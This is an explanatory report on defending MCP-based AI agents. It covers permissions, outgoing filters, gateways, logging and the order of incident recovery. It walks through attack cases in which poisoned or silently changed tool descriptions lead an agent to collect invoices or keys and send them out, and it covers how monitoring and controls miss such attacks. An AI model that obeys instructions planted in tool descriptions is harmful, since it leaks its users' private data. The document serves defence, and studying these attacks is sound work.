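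To apply such a rule, the host has to know which tools read private data, bring in outside text or send data out. MCP servers can label a tool as read-only or as one that deals with outside parties, but the labels are optional and many servers omit them. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and then delete files with it. In March 2026, developers had five proposals open for new labels or related features. The Model Context Protocol project advises using network controls or sandboxing wherever a company needs a guarantee.

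A poisoned tool description may be in the context before any tool runs, so a rule that starts with the first tool result would also start too late. The host would have to mark the session as tainted as soon as it loaded a description from an untrusted server.

These rules interrupt ordinary work, for example when a user asks an agent to read a web page and email a summary to a colleague. According to Model Context Protocol, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, while companies want more labels than exist.

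### Limiting permissions and freedom

Narrow permissions reduce what a manipulated agent can open or change, but they tend to widen over time, which OWASP calls "scope creep". The joint guidance recommends withdrawing extra rights as soon as a subtask ends, issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and checking authorization at every request.

In one of the guidance's scenarios, the system checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at startup. An attacker who compromises the agent's scheduling tool can therefore use sensitive account-management functions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, which the company had not properly separated from the support agent.

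Microsoft argues for "least agency, not just least privilege". Privilege is what an agent may access, and agency is how much it may do with that access before asking someone. In the invoice scenario, the analyst needed to see invoices, so narrower permissions might not have protected the stolen ones. The theft also required an agent free to collect thirty invoices for a question about one supplier and send them to an outside company.

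Microsoft recommends turning off the "Allow all" setting, enabling only the tools an agent needs, and requiring human approval for actions such as accessing financial data or sharing it externally. Turning off unneeded tools would not have stopped the invoice theft, because the agent sent the data through a tool the company wanted. Human approval could have stopped it if the approval prompt had shown the invoice summary.

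A read-only mode is a simple way to limit what an agent can do. About 17% of users have GitHub's mode on, according to Model Context Protocol. It would have stopped the agent in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration from opening the pull request that exposed the user's salary. But the agent could still have read the private repositories, and it might have been able to send their contents out through another tool.

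The joint guidance has the system's designers or operators decide when an action needs approval. If the agent decided, a poisoned tool description could lead it to treat a large payment as routine. The guidance also bars agents from changing their own privileges, and it recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. With that classification, a company can ask employees to approve only actions such as deleting records, instead of dozens of harmless searches.

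The guidance suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a human also approve those with high stakes. Several agents may be a weaker safeguard than they seem, because agents that use the same model and have read the same poisoned description may well make the same mistake.

### Filtering what leaves

The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that lets the agent's software contact only listed web addresses in permitted ways. Another option is data loss prevention software, which searches outgoing data for sensitive material and can block it. Microsoft's product can search the inputs to a tool call.

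A list of permitted addresses would not have stopped the invoice theft, because the data went to a server on the list. A data loss prevention filter might have, but that server legitimately received suppliers' bank details, so the filter would have had to distinguish one supplier's details from a summary of thirty invoices.

A size limit might have worked better. The NSA recommends checking that every input matches a fixed format, falls within an expected range and isn't too large. The company has to set its own limits, because a server's author decides which inputs its tools accept. Invariant Labs' adding tool accepted a free-text note, so a private key was a valid input.

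Filters also cover only the traffic that passes through them. Once data reaches a vendor's computers, the customer's filters can't stop the vendor from copying it elsewhere. Strict filters create false alarms, which can delay a real invoice. Filters that inspect everything need access to the company's most sensitive data, which makes them worth attacking.

### The publisher's agent again

The small publisher from the earlier example has 76 resources exposed under broad permissions, including 4 mailboxes and the 20 backups whose key somebody left in a document folder. Suppose an attacker poisons the mail tool, which runs on its vendor's computers. The table shows how many resources remain exposed under each control, assuming the control works as intended.

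| Control | Description malicious at approval | Description changed later | Vendor's code changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 | 4 |
| Review before approval | 0 | 76 | 4 |
| Pinned description | 76 | 0 | 4 |
| Separate agents for mail, documents and code | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Narrow permissions | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Outgoing filter that recognises keys | 56 | 56 | 4 |
| Separate agents with narrow permissions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

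Review and pinning each remove all the exposure in one case and none in the other two. Using separate agents protects the documents, the code and the backup key but leaves the four mailboxes exposed. The filter protects only the 20 backups, by stopping their key from getting out, assuming the agent cannot use the key itself. Human approval is not in the table because its effect depends on which calls the employee refuses.

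No control in the table reduces the last column to zero. A mail tool needs access to at least one mailbox, and its vendor can misuse that access as long as the publisher keeps the tool.

### Where current defences are thin

Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared 13 defences, including scanners, gateways and research prototypes. They listed 49 attacks and assigned each to the layer of an MCP system, out of six, where someone could first stop it. They then judged which attacks each defence could reasonably detect, block or limit.

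| Layer | Defences that cover any of its attacks | Highest coverage by one defence |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 8 | 44% |
| Host application | 10 | 38% |
| Client software | 8 | 36% |
| Server and tool execution | 10 | 50% |
| Network connection | 3 | 50% |
| Registry and supply chain | 9 | 100% |

These percentages are judgments about which attacks each defence is positioned to address, not measurements of how well it stops them. ToolHive, which helps companies deploy and manage MCP servers, scored 100% for registries because it addresses all six attacks in that layer, but it could still miss a particular poisoned package.

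Some of the paper's conclusions don't match its results. The text describes only one product as covering the network layer, but the results show three. That layer includes only four attacks, so a score of 50% means two of them. The text also describes registries as underdefended, although two defences cover 83% and 100% of the attacks there.

The evidence for a gap is stronger for hosts and client software, where no defence covers more than 38% of the attacks. The approval dialogs that hid tool inputs were a failure of the host, and a separate security product can't easily repair another company's dialog. Only two of the 13 defences examine how the model chooses tools and fills in their inputs, the step that tool shadowing corrupts. A company could combine several products, but the study doesn't report what share of the attacks they would cover together.

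### Are gateways worth the risk?

A gateway is a central server that passes calls between a company's agents and their tools. It can apply the approved list, the pinned descriptions, the permissions and the outgoing filter in one place, even for hosts that lack these features. It can also hold the tools' credentials, so employees don't need to keep them on their laptops. The joint guidance similarly recommends a central point that decides whether to allow each request.

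In the coverage study, the product MCP-Gateway had the highest scores for hosts (38%) and network connections (50%), but scored zero for registries. Gateways of this type restrict access on the assumption that part of the system is already compromised. Rostamzadeh and colleagues note that these gateways do not inherently detect malicious intent.

A gateway also can't control actions that don't pass through it, such as when a host's built-in file reader or a local server's code opens files directly. It would not have stopped the fake Postmark server from adding an extra recipient, because the server's code did that after receiving the call.

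The greater danger is that a gateway concentrates access. Suppose the publisher has four employees, each with an agent that can open only one mailbox, two project folders and the website's repository. A poisoned description in one agent exposes those four resources. If the employees work on different projects, an attacker who takes over a gateway holding all their credentials can reach four mailboxes, eight folders and the shared repository, or 13 resources in total, and can also switch off the checks.

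The October malware searched LiteLLM's database for AI providers' keys. An MCP gateway could also hold keys to mail and accounting systems. The NSA considers security proxies for MCP limited and still maturing, and advises caution when they handle sensitive data.

For a company with hundreds of agents and several different hosts, a gateway is probably still worth having, because otherwise the company must configure every host separately without making a mistake. The gateway would be safer if it requested short-lived credentials for each task instead of storing permanent keys. A person with two well-chosen servers would gain little from a gateway and would have another program to trust.

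### Who is responsible?

Invariant Labs calls MCP's trust in tool descriptions a "fundamental flaw" and wants changes to the protocol, the servers and the clients. Koi calls MCP's whole model "fundamentally broken". Both companies were selling products to address the problem when they made these claims.

Invariant Labs has the stronger case, because its attacks exploit the way MCP hosts put every server's descriptions into one context. Koi's main evidence is the fake Postmark server, but an attacker could have put the same line of code in an ordinary mail program. Koi is right that agents call such tools many times without anyone checking, but that also applies to tools that don't use MCP.

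The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and asks developers to build consent and access controls themselves. It says hosts "must" obtain consent before using any tool, but this is weaker than it first appears, because the specification gives such words their formal meaning only in capital letters and this "must" is in lower case. The only such word capitalised in that part of the text is "SHOULD".

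The protocol could require hosts to ask for fresh consent when a description changes, even though it can't check what a host displays on screen. It already requires clients that support authorization to name the server each token is for, although its maintainers can't inspect every client. Some developers would ignore a consent rule, but customers would have a clear standard to hold them to.

A similar dispute began in January 2026, when OX Security contacted Anthropic about the way MCP starts local servers. OX said this could let attackers run commands on the machines involved. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. The flyingpenguin blog post *Ox Security Report* quotes Anthropic as calling the design "a secure default". It also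 quotes LangChain, which makes software for building agents, as saying that the application's author has to check untrusted inputs.

The news site SecurityWeek reports that OX Security wants Anthropic to fix the design itself. It adds that GitHub's exception in OX Security's registry test proves that checks at installation are possible.

Anthropic has a point, because a local server is a program that the host has to start somehow. But many products rely on this design, and it is risky to expect every developer to add the same check. Mohiuddin reported the same address-checking flaw to five organisations, which shows how easily separate teams can leave out the same precaution.

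The NSA finds that MCP's security currently depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". In the joint guidance, the advice on design is mainly for developers, the advice on checking outside components is for developers and vendors, and the advice on running agents is for vendors and the organisations that operate the agents.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues assign the first defence against each attack to the earliest point where someone has enough information and authority to stop it. They assign rug pulls to the registry, with the host as a fallback because the harmful behaviour may appear only when the tool runs. The host matters more than the registry when a remote server's operator can rewrite its description at any time. Users can choose servers carefully and limit their tokens' permissions, but only the host's developer can build in pinning and make the host show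 the full inputs of every call.

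## How is a compromise noticed, and what does recovery take?

Security monitoring mostly flags things that don't belong, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar country, an unknown program or a connection to a suspicious address. A poisoned tool may cause none of these. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the company had approved the analyst's account, the enrichment tool and the server that received the invoices.

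Koi claims that MCP servers are missing from companies' software inventories, which is plausible because developers often install servers themselves. Its claim that they bypass "every security control" goes too far, because ordinary email logs recorded the copies that the fake Postmark server sent. Koi itself advises victims to search those logs for the address that received the copies, but few people would have searched for that address before Koi published it.

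Sometimes there is no useful log of a compromise. The NSA found that many MCP implementations record nothing, or only minimal operational data, because the protocol leaves audit requirements to developers.

### What to record

The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved, plus a hash of the result where feasible. Investigators should be able to follow a sequence of actions across sessions. The NSA also recommends feeding these logs into the company's existing monitoring, so that security staff can look for unexpected tool calls.

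Its list leaves out the tool description as it stood at the time of the call. Without that description, an investigator could see that the agent attached thirty invoices but not why. A remote server's operator can restore the original text afterwards, so the company needs its own copy of the description used in each call. A hash would show that the description had changed, but not what the new text was.

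In the invoice scenario, a full set of records would look like this.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| User's request | A question about one supplier |
| Description in force | New text asking for the last thirty unpaid invoices |
| Calls and inputs | A database query for the invoices, then an enrichment call with a summary attached |
| Identity used | The analyst's account, through the finance team's agent |
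| Results | Thirty invoices from the database, then a "validated" answer from the enrichment server |

The calls look wrong when compared with the analyst's question, and the tool description shows where the extra request came from. To join the records, the company needs the same request number in each, or at least synchronized clocks. Someone also has to decide how much extra data is suspicious, because agents often have good reason to fetch more than the user mentions.

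Microsoft recommends sending MCP servers' records to Sentinel, its system for collecting and searching security logs, and comparing them with the agent's behaviour. A company can also work out what an agent normally does and set alerts for new destinations, extra inputs or unusual queries. In the invoice scenario, the unusual query and the extra input are better clues than the destination, which the company had already approved. Microsoft gives no detection or false-alarm rate for these alerts.

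An outside server's records are also weak evidence, since whoever poisoned the server may control what it reports. It is safer for the company to record what its own agent sends and receives, either in the host or at a gateway.

Records of tool calls don't show what poisoned code does after it receives the call. With the fake Postmark server, the host's log would list only the recipient the user wanted, but the mail service's log could also show the blind copy, so comparing the two could expose the theft. If a local server's code copied files from the disk, neither log would show it, and an investigator would need the operating system's records of the files and network addresses the program used.

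### The privacy cost

A log of an agent's exact inputs can contain private emails, salaries, medical details and credentials. One of LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* describes a bug, reported in March 2026, in how the software logged the output of custom guardrails, the checks that customers add to screen requests. If a guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM could write API keys into the log in plain text. Administrators with access to the spending logs and anyone with access to the system that stored the traces could read those keys. LiteLLM rated the bug as high severity and fixed it, but listed its duration as unknown.

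Companies can remove credentials before writing a log entry, store hashes instead of full results, limit who can read the log and delete old entries. All of these except removing credentials can make an investigation harder. A hash can confirm that a document found elsewhere matches the stolen one, but investigators can't read the document from its hash. Deleting entries after 30 days protects employees, but the intrusion that led to the Vercel breach began about two months before the breach was disclosed, so the earliest entries would have been gone by then.

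A reasonable middle course is to log a short entry for every call, with the number of records and the size of the input, and to store the full text separately, where fewer people can read it and it is deleted sooner. In the invoice scenario, the number thirty would be enough to prompt a closer look.

### How three compromises came to light

Koi's scanner flagged the fake Postmark server when version 1.0.16 behaved differently from earlier versions. The March attack on LiteLLM was discovered when a bug in the malware crashed an engineer's machine, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). In the Vercel case, Context.ai stopped an intruder in March but learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens too.

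These cases give little reason to rely on detection. Users of the fake Postmark server depended on an outside company to spot the change, and more careful programming would have prevented the LiteLLM crash. Context.ai had hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike to investigate the March intrusion but didn't learn about the tokens until the following month.

Even fast detection may come too late to protect credentials. In March, the engineer's computer downloaded the malicious version of LiteLLM six minutes after the attackers uploaded it, according to FutureSearch's timeline. In October, LiteLLM's developers learned of another malicious release about 80 minutes after it came out. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the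 attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by late October.

The October attacker had been inside LiteLLM's GitHub organisation for eleven days before the release. Wang believes the attacker used two engineers' tokens to start and approve the release because this would leave fewer conspicuous entries in the audit log. The attacker had already used the organisation owner's token to switch off a repository's restrictions, which was much more conspicuous, but nobody acted on it in time to stop the release.

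PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore versions published within, for example, the last three days. This gives other people time to detect a malicious version, and it would have kept out the bad LiteLLM releases, which were gone from PyPI within hours. A cooldown can delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities. A cooldown doesn't protect users of a remote server, because the operator can change the tool without publishing a package.

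### The order of recovery

Some recovery steps can spoil others, for example by destroying evidence or exposing a new key, so the order matters.

1. Isolate the agent. Stop its scheduled jobs, disconnect the machine from the network and suspend the agent's access to other systems. In October, once LiteLLM's developers suspected that GitHub accounts had been compromised, they removed every member of their GitHub organisation except one account they were confident was safe.

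2. Preserve the records. Save the logs, the host's configuration file, the installed package and the description the server currently supplies. Cleaning up first can destroy the evidence of what the attacker took.

3. Remove the tool everywhere. LiteLLM told its users in March to check their build systems and Docker builds as well as their own computers. FutureSearch also recommends clearing the package manager's cache of earlier downloads, which could otherwise reinstall the malicious version.

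4. Check client settings and start-up files. Look for server entries, instruction files and folder approvals that nobody meant to add. The March malware tried to install a program that would keep running after the package was gone, and it also tried to spread to every machine in a company's server cluster.

5. Revoke tokens and sessions. Cancel the agent's access at each connected service and sign out the affected accounts on every device.

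6. Replace exposed keys. This means every key the machine could reach, including any that the tool never needed. If the small publisher's agent could read the folder with the backup key, the publisher should replace that key too, then test that the old one no longer works.

7. Review changes in connected applications. Look for new mail-forwarding rules, altered payment details, unfamiliar accounts and newly approved applications. The October attacker added automated jobs to LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect more tokens. If such a job stayed in place, it could collect the replacements as well.

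8. Notify those affected. For a mail tool, this includes people whose information was in the copied messages, many of whom may never have used an AI agent. Koi also advises victims to report confirmed breaches to the authorities.

A company may have to notify people more than once. Context.ai informed one customer in March, before it learned about the stolen tokens. Vercel also had to notify more customers after a wider review. Vercel took about six months to close the incident.

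LiteLLM's March advice used a different order, replacing secrets first and inspecting the machine second. Acting quickly makes sense because thieves may test stolen credentials within hours, but new keys created on an infected computer may be stolen too. Ideally, one person replaces the keys from a clean computer while another isolates and examines the infected one. Someone working alone could disconnect the infected machine, which takes a minute, then replace the keys from a clean computer and examine the infected one last.

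### Access that survives removal

Removing a package such as the fake Postmark server from a public registry doesn't uninstall the copies people already have. Uninstalling a copy stops it, but the attacker may have gained other access by then.

| What the attacker has | Does removing the tool end it? | What does? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence through the tool's description | Usually | Removing the tool |
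| A copied key | No | Cancelling the key at every system that accepts it |
| A copied OAuth token | No | Revoking it, or waiting for it to expire |
| A signed-in session | No | Signing out all sessions |
| A hidden program or changed setting | No | Cleaning or rebuilding the machine |
| Copied documents or emails | No | Nothing |

A copied key can remain useful for months, as LiteLLM's October breach shows. In May, LiteLLM's developers accidentally published the master key to their internal agent system. They quickly removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. An attacker used it on October 10, more than four months later.

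Credentials that expire quickly, or that nobody has to store, reduce this risk. According to PyPI, LiteLLM switched to short-lived upload tokens after the March attack. In October its developers replaced the key that signed their Docker images, and by mid-November they had stopped using a stored signing key. Short-lived upload tokens did not prevent the October attack, because the attacker controlled the release pipeline.

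An OAuth token lets a program work without the password, so it may stay active after the password changes, although some services cancel it. Two-factor authentication, which adds a second check such as a code from a phone, may not stop a stolen token either. According to Wang, GitHub treated the token stolen from LiteLLM as having already passed that check, so it didn't repeat the check even for sensitive changes to the organisation.

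To end this access, the user or an administrator usually has to remove the program's permission from the account's list of connected applications. Deleting the program from a laptop or shutting down the vendor's servers doesn't remove that permission. Context.ai closed the environment where the March intrusion took place, but that alone would not cancel a Google token somebody had already copied from it.

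The whole list of approved applications is worth checking, because an attacker who took over the account could have approved another one under an innocent-looking name. Some services keep accepting an access token until it expires, even after the user has removed the permission behind it. If the token lasts an hour, the thief may have up to an hour of access left, so the account's activity log for that hour needs checking too.
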